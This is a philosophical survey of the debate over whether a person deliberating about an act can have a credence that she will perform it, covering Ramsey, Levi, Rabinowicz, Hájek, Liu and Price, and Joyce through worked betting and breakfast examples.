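She only has to pick the largest number. Her credence that the train will run affects two of the rows, because the 8.5 depends on it, but her credence that she will go to the station affects none. If she takes the side bet and goes, an observer learns that she prefers 10.5 to the alternatives, but not how confident she was of going.

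Liu and Price compare Ramsey's model to a row of switches that a person can turn on or off as she likes. An observer works out her credences from the switches she turns on. If he adds a switch that pays out according to the position of another switch, he has attached a reward to that position. They think the difficulty concerns only gambles that she is considering now, and they call a bet on whether she will later accept a gamble "quite unproblematic".

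Liu and Price also limit their conclusion to Ramsey's model, which is easy to extend. In their example, a man carries a digital assistant that estimates how likely he is to do various things. If he and the device together count as one agent, that agent has credences about the actions he is now considering. They mean the example to be trivial, but it shows that the thesis can hold for one model of an agent and fail for another. So the table shows that Ramsey's method can't detect a credence about going to the station, but not that the traveller lacks one.

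### Whether a credence needs a betting rate

Rabinowicz's objection to Levi starts with the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. She is willing to pull out and accelerate, but if she doubts whether she will pull out, she isn't willing to accelerate. In the same way, the diner may be willing to buy a bet on the red *and* order the red without being willing to buy the bet on its own. If she is 99 per cent sure of ordering the red, a bet that pays 10 is worth 9.90 to her, so 9.99 is too much to pay for the bet on its own. Rabinowicz thinks only her willingness to buy the bet on its own could reveal her credence.

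Levi replied in 2007 by describing two contexts. In the first, ordering the red is one of the diner's options, and therefore so is buying the bet and ordering the red. An option in his sense is something she is certain she would carry out if she chose it, so she can't have the motorist's kind of doubt. In the second, she controls only the bet, not the wine. She can then be uncertain which wine she will have, and the price she will pay for the bet depends on how likely she thinks the red is. Her preference for the red won't affect that price unless she is guilty of wishful thinking. Levi allows her a credence in this context because she isn't deliberating about the wine. He denies that she has a betting rate for the red independently of the context.

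Levi is right that the context matters, but Rabinowicz is worried about something else. He distinguishes betting on an act from deciding to do it. The diner can be certain that she would carry out any decision she made and still doubt whether her bet will lead her to decide on the red. Suppose she has to accept or refuse the bet at seven o'clock, and keeps thinking about the wine until she orders five minutes later. Levi would have to say that at seven she is either choosing the wine or not yet deliberating about it. Neither describes her well, because she is halfway through making up her mind.

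Rabinowicz concedes that if all credences were betting rates, a deliberating person would have no credences about her options. He concludes that the link between credence and betting is looser than Spohn and Levi assume. Beliefs guide action, including betting, but if offering a bet changes a credence, the bet can't measure what the credence was before.

Hájek makes the same point with an example that involves no choice between options. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If a bet paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he can imagine himself still awake at five in the morning, in a panic. It would be wrong to infer that he has no credence about falling asleep, or that it was low before the bet was offered.

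Rabinowicz and Eriksson give further examples. An offer may come from someone who seems to know more about the matter, or a person who is fairly sure that she will be happy next week may bet on it and then be miserable worrying about losing. Ramsey noticed the general difficulty and compared it to measuring an electric force by introducing a charge, which can disturb the force. Hájek adds that Levi doesn't always take a person's credences to match the bets she would accept. Some philosophers defend conditionalization by arguing that a person who violates it will accept a series of seemingly fair bets that together guarantee a loss. Levi answers that she would see the loss coming and refuse some of the bets.

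These examples refute a strict identification of credences with betting rates, and both betting arguments depend on that identification. But the sleep and wine examples differ when the stakes are small. A bet of ten cents wouldn't keep Hájek awake, so the price he would pay for it would be a good guide to his confidence. Reducing the stake doesn't help with the wine when the diner knows that the red is better, because she would still pay almost a cent for a bet that pays one cent if she orders the red. A defender of the thesis could therefore say that small bets measure most credences well enough, and that credences about one's present options are a special case.

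Rabinowicz replies by replacing the diner's ordinary bet with a commitment. She agrees on a price for a bet that she will order the red, and the other party decides afterwards whether she has to buy it or sell it. She doesn't know which it will be, so the agreement gives her no extra reason to order either wine. Suppose the bet pays 10 and her credence in ordering the red is 0.7. At a price of 7, both buying and selling have an expected value of 0. At a price of 6, buying has an expected value of 1 and selling −1. If she judges an agreement by the lower of these two values, as one rule for decisions under uncertainty recommends, she will accept only at 7.

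Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain, and that other rules give different answers. Under Levi's own rule, she would decline even at 7, because she could lose money. The calculation also assumes her credence of 0.7. It shows how such a credence could affect her betting, which answers the charge that it would have no connection with betting at all, but it gives no reason to believe that she has the credence.

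By this stage Levi and Rabinowicz disagree less than their titles suggest. Levi agrees that the diner's betting rate, if she has one while she is choosing, doesn't reveal how strongly she believes that she will order the red. They still disagree about whether such a belief would be useful to her. Rabinowicz thinks it may help her decide, for instance, which options deserve more thought.

### Do the betting arguments cover later acts?

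Hájek remarks that Spohn's betting argument never mentions deliberation, so it should apply equally to future acts the person isn't deliberating about. If he is right, Spohn can't use it to distinguish tonight's wine from next month's. Rabinowicz had raised a similar problem for his own repaired version of the argument. Suppose that tonight someone offers the diner a bet that pays a large prize if she orders white next month. She will expect to accept the bet and order the white, so the offer raises her credence that she will order it. By the argument's standard, she has no credence about next month's wine either.

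Rabinowicz considers a reply that defenders of the thesis could give. Suppose the diner knows that she will forget the bet as soon as she has made it and be reminded of it only after next month's dinner. The bet then can't affect what she orders, so the price she will pay for it can measure her credence. A bet on the wine she is choosing now can't work this way, because she would have no time to forget it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson regard forgotten bets as a heavy idealization. The more unusual the bets have to be, the less plausible it is to explain what a credence is in terms of them.

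Spohn discusses later acts in the paragraph after his betting argument. His example is the remark that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes this to mean that he is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, and not to express a real probability for an act. Such a situation might arise because the temperature is above 20 degrees, fashion demands shorts, or someone offers him 1,000 marks to wear them. He adds that such a remark is out of place once he has to decide whether to wear them.

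So Hájek is right about the betting argument itself, but Spohn's next paragraph suggests how to limit it. On his account, uncertainty about a later act is uncertainty about the reasons one will have. The example of the 1,000 marks also shows how a bet interferes. A bet on wearing shorts offers him money for wearing them, so it makes him more likely to have a good reason to wear them. How much more likely depends on the size of the bet, which Spohn doesn't pursue.

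### Leaving a job, with small and large bets

An example with invented numbers shows how the size matters. Suppose leaving her job is worth 0 to a woman and keeping it is worth *D*, and she will do whichever is better. The bets are in the same units, and she pays for a bet whether or not she wins it.

Suppose first that she is deciding tonight and knows that *D* is 5. She will pay almost 1 for a bet that pays 1 if she keeps the job, since she wants to keep it anyway. She will pay nothing for a bet that pays 1 if she leaves, because she would have to give up a job worth 5 to win it. Her betting rates are 1 and 0, as in Levi's argument.

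Now suppose that she will decide next month. She will know *D* by then, but tonight she thinks that every value from −5 to 15 is equally likely. Without a bet she will leave if *D* is below 0, and a quarter of the range is below 0, so her credence in leaving is 0.25. A bet that pays *S* if she leaves has two effects:

- If *D* turns out to be below 0, she leaves as she would have done anyway and collects *S*. The chance of this is 0.25.
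- If *D* turns out to be between 0 and *S*, the bet tips her into leaving. She collects *S* but gives up a job worth *D*, so on average she gains only *S*/2. The chance of this is *S*/20.

If *D* is higher than *S*, she keeps the job and wins nothing. For payouts up to 15, the most she should pay for the bet is therefore

0.25 × *S* + (*S*/20) × (*S*/2) = 0.25*S* + *S*²/40,

and dividing by *S* gives a betting rate of 0.25 + *S*/40. The table compares this with her rate for the same bet if she is deciding tonight.

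| Payout if she leaves | Betting rate, deciding tonight (*D* = 5) | Betting rate, deciding next month (*D* unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.275 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2525 |

In both situations, she would pay 5 for a bet that pays 10, partly because the bet would give her a reason to leave. Her price for a bet of that size therefore doesn't distinguish the two situations. As the payout shrinks, her rate for next month approaches 0.25, which is her credence in leaving without a bet. Her rate for tonight falls to 0 and stays there, because she already knows she has a good reason to keep the job.

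So Liu and Price are a little too quick to call bets on future choices unproblematic, since a bet on next month's decision also interferes with what it measures. But the interference shrinks as the payout shrinks, leaving her uncertainty about *D*. This doesn't depend on her forgetting the bet. If she did forget it, the rate would be exactly 0.25 at any payout, and if she remembers it, the rate is almost the same when the bet is small enough.

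The example also shows that Rabinowicz and Eriksson's very rough formula for when a bet is acceptable needs correcting. The formula is that the bet's rate must not exceed the person's credence that the proposition would be true if she made the bet, given that she has the opportunity. If the bet pays 10, she will leave whenever *D* is below 10, which has a chance of 0.75. By this formula, she could pay up to 7.5 for the bet, but she should pay only 5, because in many of the cases where she wins, she gives up a job she would have preferred to keep.

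Small bets don't remove every kind of interference. If her manager offers the bet and seems to know what the job will be like next month, even a one-cent offer may change her mind about *D*. If she thinks there is a real chance the two options will be exactly equal, the smallest prize could decide between them.

A stricter objection also survives at any stake. While someone is offering her the bet, accepting it is one of her present options, so on the strong thesis she has no credence that she will accept. With a payout of 10, her credence in leaving is 0.75 if she accepts and 0.25 if she declines. If she also had an unconditional credence in leaving of, say, 0.35, she could work out her credence in accepting:

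(0.35 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.2.

Rabinowicz concludes that a defender of the strong thesis must also deny her the 0.35. This applies only while the offer is open, so the objection doesn't arise when nobody is offering her a bet. Even during the offer, she can still price the bet, because the calculation uses her credences about *D*, not her credence that she will accept.

In this example, whether she knows *D* matters more than the date. If she were deciding tonight but had to accept or refuse a small bet on her choice before working out what the job was worth to her, the price she would pay would again reflect her uncertainty. Levi could say that having to decide on the bet first makes the job a later choice, even if only by ten minutes. If she can wait, she will finish comparing the options and then bet at a rate of 1 or 0, but by then she will have stopped deliberating.

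## Ordering toast tomorrow, and Ramsey's remark on the future self

The woman who will decide about her job next month could put a price on a small bet about what she would do, because she didn't yet know what her reasons would be. Liu and Price illustrate the same contrast without bets. On a guest's first morning at a cheap bed and breakfast, the owner asks her whether she will have toast today and whether she expects to order it tomorrow.

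Her answer about today is an order. If she says yes and doesn't eat the toast, the owner can still charge her for it, and if she says no, she can't complain that there isn't any. When she answers about tomorrow, she is only telling the owner how she thinks she will decide. If she says yes every day and never orders toast the next morning, the owner has some reason to be annoyed, but not to charge her.

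The owner could charge her by changing the house rules so that guests had to order toast a day in advance. She would then have to answer "Will you have toast tomorrow?" by making a decision, although the breakfast would be the same. As with the concert ticket, what matters is when the guest decides, not when she eats the toast.

After a week of wrong forecasts, the owner loses patience. She asks the guest whether she will have toast with her breakfast, and whether she expects to order toast *today*. The second question is sarcastic, but Liu and Price think it is also odd in itself. They ask why it seems so out of place to ask the guest to predict her order when she is already deciding whether to have toast.

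Perhaps the reason is practical, and she can't choose and predict at the same time. Liu and Price compare this to a machine that chooses between left and right by unplugging its own processor and tossing it like a coin. The machine can't weigh evidence about the toss while its processor is in the air, but one that tossed a small coin inside itself could go on estimating the result. Whether people are more like the first machine or the second is an empirical question. Alternatively, the prediction may be pointless, because her expectation changes too fast to be worth reporting until she orders, and after that there is nothing left to predict.

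None of this shows that a forecast would be irrational. A guest who is still hesitating may say, "Probably, but give me a minute", and the owner may get the bread out. Liu and Price want a stronger reason to think that the request to decide excludes the request to predict. They find it in how people know their own minds, and they think Ramsey had already seen the distinction this reason rests on.

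### Ramsey on the man with the cake

Ramsey's *General Propositions and Causality* is mainly about laws of nature. He wrote it in the summer of 1929 and died the following January, aged 26. His editor, R. B. Braithwaite, published it in *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1931) and called the last papers in that volume "fragmentary and tentative". The debate about self-prediction relies on a few sentences and a footnote in the paper, which do not amount to a finished doctrine.

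Ramsey thought a law such as "all men are mortal" is a rule for forming expectations. Someone who accepts it will regard anyone she meets as mortal. People use such rules when they deliberate, because they have to work out what will happen if they do one thing or another.

In Ramsey's example, a man doesn't eat a cake because he expects it to make him ill. We think he is wrong about the cake. But suppose that "if I eat it, I shall be ill" means only "either I don't eat it or I shall be ill". That is true simply because he doesn't eat it, so we don't seem to disagree with him. Ramsey's solution is that the man's degree of belief that he will be ill *given* that he eats the cake differs from ours. In a footnote, Ramsey explains that people argue about such things by adding the condition hypothetically to what they know and then arguing about what would follow.

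The man can do this without asking how likely he is to eat the cake. Ramsey says that one can evidently have a degree of belief in a result given an act "without a definite degree of belief" in the act, the act "not being an intellectual problem". He means that the man isn't trying to discover whether he will eat the cake, because that is up to him.

These remarks are weaker than the strong thesis. Ramsey says that a person can do without a definite credence about his act, but not that he must, or that having one would be irrational. Liu and Price attribute more to him. They say that Ramsey seems to reject such credences on conceptual grounds, as well as because of how he measured belief. They are right that his 1926 method has no place for these credences, although he wrote at the time that the person in his model had opinions about all propositions. But in the 1929 passage Ramsey describes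 a credence that the man doesn't need, and showing that he can't have it takes a further argument.

By then Ramsey was also dissatisfied with his earlier theory. In another note from 1929, he says its defect was that it treated partial belief as something for a psychologist to define and measure. He now thinks that an onlooker gains nothing from calling someone's belief two-thirds certain unless the believer uses the number himself, as he may when making a practical decision. This suggests asking what the guest would use a credence for. She can order or refuse toast at breakfast without one, but the evening before, a credence about tomorrow's toast could help her decide whether to buy a pot of jam.

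### The present act as "ultimate contingency"

Later in the essay, Ramsey asks why the past seems settled and the future doesn't. He rejects the suggestion that nothing happening now could change our opinion of the past, since new evidence obviously can. His answer is that our present choice is irrelevant, for us, to any past event. Other people can treat the choice as a sign of the past, and so can we later. For example, the owner may infer from an order of toast that the guest had a small supper, but the guest doesn't find out what she had for supper by deciding to order toast. Ramsey then says that in a sense my present action is "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency".

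Some invented numbers show how this fits with the absence of a credence about the act. Suppose the guest is 90 per cent confident that the baker delivered bread last night, and her ordering toast wouldn't be evidence about it either way:

P(delivered | she orders) = P(delivered | she doesn't order) = 0.9.

Her credence that the baker came is then 0.9 however likely she is to order toast, and it can be 0.9 even if she has no credence about ordering. Compare her credence that the dining room will smell of toast in ten minutes. Say this is 0.95 if she orders and 0.3 if she doesn't, because another guest may want some. Without conditions, it is

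0.3 + 0.65 × P(she orders),

which has no definite value if she has no credence about ordering. So a gap about her present act extends to later events that depend on the act, but it doesn't extend to the past. This agrees with the way Ramsey distinguishes the two, since for him the past is what we can know about without knowing our present intentions.

Price drew on this passage for his claim that a person who is choosing has no evidence about what she will do. Hájek finds no argument for the crowding-out thesis in it. At most, he finds the claim that some evidence about her choice, such as her past orders, is available to others but not to her. He thinks this doesn't show that she has no evidence at all. He also expects that Ramsey would have been happy to give her a subjective probability even if she had no evidence.

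Hájek notes that even this reading needs an extra step. Ramsey says that the act is irrelevant to the past, while Price needs the past to be irrelevant to the act. In probability theory, each normally implies the other. For example, if ordering toast doesn't make a small supper any more likely, then a small supper doesn't make ordering toast any more likely. But Hájek finds it surprising that Ramsey put the point this way if he meant that her past is no evidence about her choice.

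There is a possible explanation. To say that the supper is irrelevant to the order is to say that

P(she orders | small supper) = P(she orders),

and the right-hand side is a credence that, in Ramsey's view, she may not have. The claim that the order is irrelevant to the supper only requires her to compare two credences about the supper, one given that she orders and one given that she doesn't. Someone with no credence about her own act can therefore state the point only as Ramsey does. This makes the passage consistent with a credence gap, but it doesn't make it an argument for one, so Hájek's verdict stands.

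Ramsey's claim about irrelevance is also open to dispute. In the example of the friend who ordered lamb or fish to match the diner's wine, the diner's choice of wine seems to be evidence, for her as well as for onlookers, about what the kitchen is already cooking. Evidential decision theorists let her use that evidence in choosing. Ramsey's claim rules this out, but he doesn't discuss such cases.

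### The footnote on the future self

Ramsey attached his footnote about future acts to the phrase about what we have the power to make true or false. In it he says that a person can treat her own future voluntary action as an intellectual problem, asking "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but "only by dissociating one's future self".

Liu and Price take the footnote to confine the gap to present actions. That is broadly right, since Ramsey does allow predictions of later ones, but the word "only" shows that he allows them on a condition. A future act seems to start out within the person's power, like the act she is choosing now, and she has to take a special step before she can predict it.

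His question also suggests a particular kind of future act. People keep up things they have begun or are thinking of beginning, such as a diet, a correspondence or a course of training. The guest hasn't decided anything about tomorrow's toast, so she has nothing to keep up. Ramsey's question is closer to that of Vavova's runner, who wonders whether she will still be training in two months. The person in Ramsey's footnote also uses the word "able", as though continuing a diet were a matter of strength, when it is mostly a matter of choosing to continue.

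So the footnote may be about a harder case than ordering toast. It would be odd to call the guest estranged from herself because she says tonight that she will probably want toast tomorrow. The charge makes more sense if she starts a diet tonight while saying that she will probably give it up by Thursday. The footnote is too short to show whether Ramsey meant dissociation to cover both cases.

### Joyce's evidential autonomy thesis

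Joyce gives his version of the limit to present acts in his 2007 paper on Newcomb problems. In these problems, someone has predicted a person's choice and arranged things accordingly, as the diner's friend does with the food. Richard Jeffrey came to think that these aren't real decisions, because the person can't see her choice as free when she has so much evidence linking it to what has already happened. Joyce answers that a person who is deliberating is free to believe what she wants about her own actions.

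Joyce calls this the evidential autonomy thesis. In the version Liu and Price quote, a deliberator who sees herself as free "need not" make her beliefs about what she will do fit the evidence she already had. Joyce presents the thesis as common ground between rival schools of decision theory. He cites Pearl, a defender of causal decision theory, who says that actions change the probabilities that acts normally obey. He also cites Price, who was then defending evidential decision theory and says that people treat free actions as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects.

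In a footnote, Joyce restricts the thesis to acts that the agent is deliberating about now and that she thinks depend only on her decision. He adds that the freedom doesn't extend to acts that will result from future deliberations. The guest may therefore set aside her record when she orders today's toast, but not when the owner asks her about tomorrow's. If the kitchen often runs out of bread, she can't ignore that even today, because her decision settles only whether she orders toast, not whether she gets it.

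Joyce bases the thesis on the claim that a belief about one's own decision makes itself true if one forms it while deliberating. Liu and Price doubt that this is enough. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence is showing after a toss is true because it is showing. That doesn't entitle anyone, before the toss, to ignore evidence that the coin is biased. If deliberation is different, something must entitle the guest to ignore her record while she is choosing, and not just afterwards.

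Liu and Price raise a similar question about Joyce's claim that it is always a fallacy to reason "I will probably do this, so I should". Someone might order toast just to prove her own prediction right. They think this would be a rather self-satisfied reason but not obviously an absurd one. They distinguish it from the fallacy because her reason is her *memory* of having made the prediction, not the credence itself. It would be absurd to base the decision on a credence that can only come from the decision.

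They also think that "need not" is too weak, because it suggests that the guest may still use the evidence if she likes. In their view, she has stopped weighing evidence about her act altogether, so she doesn't have the option of following it. This seems too strong as it stands. Suppose she remembers that she has ordered toast three times and left most of it each time. She can use that memory as a reason not to order, because it is evidence of how much she is likely to enjoy the toast. She still considers the fact while deciding, but she treats it as information about the toast rather than about herself, as the owner does.

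### Transparency

The explanation that Liu and Price prefer comes from Richard Moran's book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), which doesn't discuss the crowding-out thesis. If someone asks the guest whether she believed yesterday that it would rain today, she tries to remember. But if someone asks whether she believes that it is raining now, she looks out of the window instead of examining her beliefs. She answers the question about her belief by answering a question about the weather. The philosopher Roy Edgley called this feature of one's own thinking its "transparency".

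Moran explains it by distinguishing two ways of asking about one's own mind. A theoretical inquiry ends in a true description of one's state, while a deliberative inquiry ends in forming or endorsing an attitude. When the guest looks out of the window, she finds out what she believes by making up her mind about the rain. Moran thinks people couldn't rely on theoretical inquiry alone, because someone who treated everything in her mind as mere data about herself would no longer have beliefs to study.

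Moran applies the same idea to action. Someone who asks himself "What am I going to do now?" normally answers by considering what would be good, desirable or feasible to do. He then knows what he is going to do, and can tell others, because he has decided. Moran grants that a person may know what he will do purely by prediction, but says that people don't know it this way in normal cases of free action.

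Liu and Price conclude that deliberating about a matter, whether the weather or breakfast, excludes a theoretical inquiry into one's own view of it. The crowding-out thesis is the practical case of this general point. This explains why the sarcastic question "Do you expect to order toast today?" is odd. When the guest tries to answer it, she finds herself asking whether to order toast, which the owner has already asked her. The point applies only to her own current attitudes. A question about what she believed yesterday, or what someone else believes, remains a question about a person and does not turn into a question about the world.

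Liu and Price hear a clash when someone says how likely she is to do something and adds that she is making up her mind as she speaks. They compare it to G. E. Moore's paradox. There is something wrong with saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it", even though it could be true, while "It was raining, but I didn't believe it" is ordinary. The comparison is suggestive, but the clash Liu and Price describe is much weaker, since people often say things like "I'll probably have toast, but I haven't decided".

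Their version of the thesis is compatible with that remark. It allows the guest a credence that results from tentative deliberation, so by "probably" she may just mean that she is leaning toward toast. It rules out only a credence that she reaches, while still deciding, by treating herself as an object of study, for example by counting her past orders. It is therefore much weaker than the strong thesis.

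Suppose that last night the guest thought it 70 per cent likely that she would order toast this morning. Hájek objects that, on the crowding-out thesis, she must lose this credence when she starts to deliberate and regain it when she stops, although she hasn't received any evidence in the meantime.

Liu and Price reply with the example of Miss Marple, the detective. Until lunch she was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent confident, and there is no other number to give. Liu and Price think that any real person who takes time to revise her beliefs will have gaps like this, and that the gaps are harmless. Marple may still remember the 75 per cent, just as an airport arrivals board could keep a record of what it displayed before it began to update, but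 there is no longer the normal reason for anyone to be guided by the old figure.

The reply works well against the complaint that gaps are intolerable in themselves, but less well as an account of what Marple believes. If the police asked her, halfway round the garden, whether they should watch the butler tonight, she would have to rely on some rough degree of confidence, and it would be odd if she had none. Liu and Price also acknowledge that the cases differ, since Marple is revising her opinion because she learned something at lunch, while the guest has only sat down to breakfast. They appeal to transparency to explain why deliberation can suspend a credence without new evidence, so the comparison with Marple can't support the thesis on its own.

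Transparency also isn't confined to the present quite as neatly as Liu and Price suggest. If someone asks the guest whether she will still believe next year that Paris is in France, she will think about Paris, not about her future psychology. She takes her present reasons as a guide to her later ones, which is fine as long as she expects both the facts and her judgement to stay the same. She may answer the question about tomorrow's toast in the same way, saying yes because toast seems a good idea tonight. Her answer is still only a forecast, because she will choose again in the morning. But she reached it by the method she would use to decide, and that method has given the wrong answer for a week.

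### Predicting oneself and predicting someone else

If dissociation means treating one's future self like another person, the guest should predict her own breakfast much as she would predict a fellow guest's. The two predictions are alike in some ways but very different in others.

She usually has more evidence about herself. She knows how hungry she tends to be in the mornings, and she may know that she refused toast on Tuesday only because she had a headache. The slight inclination, or "tickle", that Hájek appeals to helps her much less in predicting whether she will order toast tomorrow than whether she will order it today, because she can feel only tonight's inclination and will act on the one she has tomorrow. Suppose that on ten evenings she has felt sure that she would want toast, and that she ordered it on three of the following mornings. Her credence tonight should then be nearer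 to 0.3 than to 1, however appealing toast seems.

Psychologists have found that people tend to make the guest's mistake. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked people to predict whether they and others would act generously, for instance by buying flowers for a charity, and compared the predictions with what people did. Participants overestimated their own generosity but were considerably more accurate about other people's, partly because they considered how people generally behave only when predicting what others would do.

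Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) found something similar in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, a set of studies of how people predict when they will finish tasks. Students expected to finish sooner than they did. When they thought aloud about a task, they focused on their plans for it and paid little attention to how long earlier tasks had taken. The optimism disappeared when the researchers made them connect their past experience with the prediction. Observers predicting other people's completion times relied more on the past and, if anything, overestimated how long the work would take.

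These findings suggest that people can predict their own conduct in roughly the way they predict other people's, and that doing so can make their forecasts more accurate. But the findings concern later acts, so they can't show whether people have credences about a choice while they are making it. Completion times are also an imperfect comparison for ordering toast, since a student may finish late because the work was harder than it looked, without ever choosing to delay it.

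A less obvious difference is in how the guest can influence her own order and someone else's. She can affect what a fellow guest will order by recommending the marmalade or finishing it, and she can affect her own order in similarly indirect ways, such as by eating a large supper. Ramsey says that we know we can affect our own future, so dissociation can't mean regarding it as beyond our influence. The guest can predict that she probably won't want toast after a large supper and still decide how much to eat. But she may also be able to settle her own order by making up her mind tonight, which she can't do for the fellow guest. If she does, she is no longer forecasting, so dissociation requires her to leave tomorrow's choice open.

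The guest can estimate the chance that she will order toast tomorrow while still caring about the result, just as a mother can estimate her son's chances in an examination while hoping very much that he passes. The guest will eat the toast and pay for it, so she has a greater stake in her own breakfast than in anyone else's. That may bias her estimate, and it may be a reason to consult the owner's records. But she would still be making an estimate, and she can correct the bias by getting better evidence rather than by caring less.

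Responsibility raises the hardest problem, partly because Liu and Price use it to explain why the limit is more than practical. Suppose the guest has a phone that predicts whether she will order toast. Liu and Price expect Moran to say that the phone's prediction isn't hers, because the phone doesn't share responsibility for the outcome of her deliberation. They compare the phone to a device that predicts what a tennis umpiring system will rule. The device may be reliable, but the system still has to make the ruling.

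Unlike the phone, tomorrow's guest will be the same person, and she will get the bill if she orders toast and leaves it. If the exclusion depended only on who is responsible for the act, it ought to cover her choice tomorrow as well as her choice today. A defender can reply that she exercises her responsibility for tomorrow's order by choosing tomorrow, and that tonight she is responsible only for giving the owner an honest forecast. That seems right about toast, and it makes dissociation a modest step, in which she regards tomorrow's order as her own free choice but uses the evidence to predict it.

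The step is more questionable when she can act now to change what she is forecasting. Suppose the owner serves breakfast only until nine and asks whether the guest will be up in time. "Probably not" may be accurate, given a month of late mornings. But if she has an alarm clock on the bedside table, the owner can reasonably ask why she doesn't set it. She can use her record to estimate how likely she is to oversleep, but she still has to decide tonight whether to set the alarm.

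## Next Tuesday's pizza and the attempt to confine the thesis to the present choice

Most defenders of the crowding-out thesis apply it only to the choice a person is making now, so they let the guest forecast tomorrow's toast. This restriction works as long as her choices on different days are unrelated, but they are often related. In Hájek's example, someone is choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday, when the local pub sells two pizzas for the price of one. She believes that she will choose the same way next Tuesday, because she will have the same reasons then. If she thinks it 60 per cent likely that she will have pizza next Tuesday, she must also think it 60 per cent likely that she will have it tonight. The thesis rules out the credence about tonight, so it must also rule out the one about next Tuesday, even though that choice is a week away.

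### How the gap spreads

Hájek adds that a mere correlation between the two choices is enough. Suppose the diner thinks that pizza next week has a probability of 0.9 if she has pizza tonight and 0.2 if she has Chinese. Then

P(next week) = 0.9 × P(tonight) + 0.2 × (1 − P(tonight)) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(tonight).

If her credence in pizza next week is 0.62, she can work backwards, using a formula that Rabinowicz gives for any event whose probability depends on the present choice:

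P(tonight) = (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.6.

She can't keep all three numbers and have no credence about tonight. She could avoid the conflict by giving up the 0.9 and the 0.2, but someone choosing needs to know what each option is likely to lead to. It makes more sense for a defender of the thesis to give up the 0.62. Rabinowicz cites Spohn and Levi for the point that the gap extends to such events.

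Without a credence about tonight, she can say only that the probability of pizza next week lies between 0.2 and 0.9. She can't narrow this range without implying something about tonight. If she put next week's pizza between 0.55 and 0.69, tonight's would have to lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Even saying "I'll probably have pizza next Tuesday" would commit her to a credence above 0.43 for tonight. Levi's version of the thesis is stricter, since it rules out indeterminate credences as well as exact ones. On his version, 0.2 and 0.9 are only the credences about next week that she would have after making one choice or the other.

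Hájek finds a similar problem with options that are specific ways of doing something more general. Suppose he is deciding whether to go to Italy on holiday and is 90 per cent confident that he will go somewhere on holiday. He can't be more than 90 per cent confident that he will go to Italy, so he already has a partial opinion about one of his options. To avoid this, he would have to either be certain that he will go on holiday or have no credence about it.

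The exemption for conditional credences is also narrower than it looks because, as Rabinowicz points out, conditional credences running in both directions can fix an unconditional one. If the diner's credence that she had pizza tonight, supposing that she has it next Tuesday, is 0.87, then, given the 0.9 and the 0.2, her credence in pizza tonight has to be 0.6. No other value gives that result (0.6 × 0.9 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87). The strong thesis therefore can't allow her all three conditional credences together, though it allows each separately.

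How much she loses depends on how closely the two choices are linked:

| Pizza next week, given pizza tonight | Pizza next week, given Chinese tonight | What she can say about next week while choosing tonight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | exactly 0.55 |

When the link is weak, as in the third row, the gap hardly matters, since few people have more exact opinions about next week's dinner anyway. It matters most for people who choose consistently. Settled habits should make a person easier to predict, yet someone who has them can't forecast next Tuesday's dinner while she reads tonight's menu, whereas someone who picks on a whim can.

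### Which later choices the thesis spares

Rabinowicz concludes that the restricted thesis allows a person to predict those later choices that are causally and probabilistically independent of what she can do now. He adds that she may not be facing any choice at present, in which case the thesis doesn't prevent her from making a forecast. The diner can therefore have a credence about next Tuesday's choice while she is on the bus to the pub, but she has to give it up when she opens the menu, unless tonight's choice is no evidence about next week's.

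This affects the guest at the bed and breakfast, whose landlady asked about today's toast and tomorrow's together. If ordering toast today makes the guest more likely to order it tomorrow, she can't estimate tomorrow's chances until she has answered the question about today. She can still say how likely she is to want toast tomorrow *if* she has it today. Similarly, in a 1991 remark that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi allows the agent to have probabilities for what he will choose at the second stage *if* he chooses a given option at the first.

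A defender can argue that conditional forecasts are all a person needs. Suppose someone offers the diner, for 5, a voucher that will be worth 10 to her if she has pizza next Tuesday. If she has pizza tonight, the voucher is worth 9 and she should buy it. If she has Chinese, it is worth 2 and she shouldn't. She can choose her dinner first and then decide about the voucher, or she can compare "pizza and voucher" with "Chinese and no voucher". Neither method uses the unconditional forecast of 0.62. She would need that only if she had to decide about the voucher before choosing her dinner, and then the dinner would itself be a later choice, by the reply Levi could give about bets.

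This is a good reply to the charge that the gap would stop her from planning, but it doesn't restore the simple view that she can predict her later choices but not her present one. The gap also extends beyond her own choices. Hájek imagines having a twin who faces the same decision and will, he believes, choose as he does. The thesis implies that he can have no credence about his twin's choice while he is making his own. If the twin has already ordered, the gap covers a past event, which conflicts with Ramsey's view that our present choice is irrelevant, for us, to the past.

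Rabinowicz mentions a harder problem for the restriction, the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver has to leave the motorway at the second of two exits. They look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. To decide whether to turn off, he may need to estimate how likely he is to turn off at the other exit. But he knows that he has the same beliefs and preferences at both exits and decides in the same way, so his estimate applies equally to the exit in front of him. If the thesis rules out a credence about this exit, it therefore also rules out one about the other. Rabinowicz thinks that decision theory could mostly accommodate the strong thesis, but he grants that the thesis might cause trouble here.

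Hájek also describes someone who knows a lot about two people facing decisions and knows that she is one of them, but not which. If she has credences about both decisions, one of those credences is about her own decision. Even if she is 99.9 per cent sure which person she is, she could be mistaken, and then the credence she takes to be about a stranger's decision would be about hers. She can be sure of obeying the thesis only by having no credence about either decision. Hájek finds it odd that she could break a rule of rationality without being able to tell.

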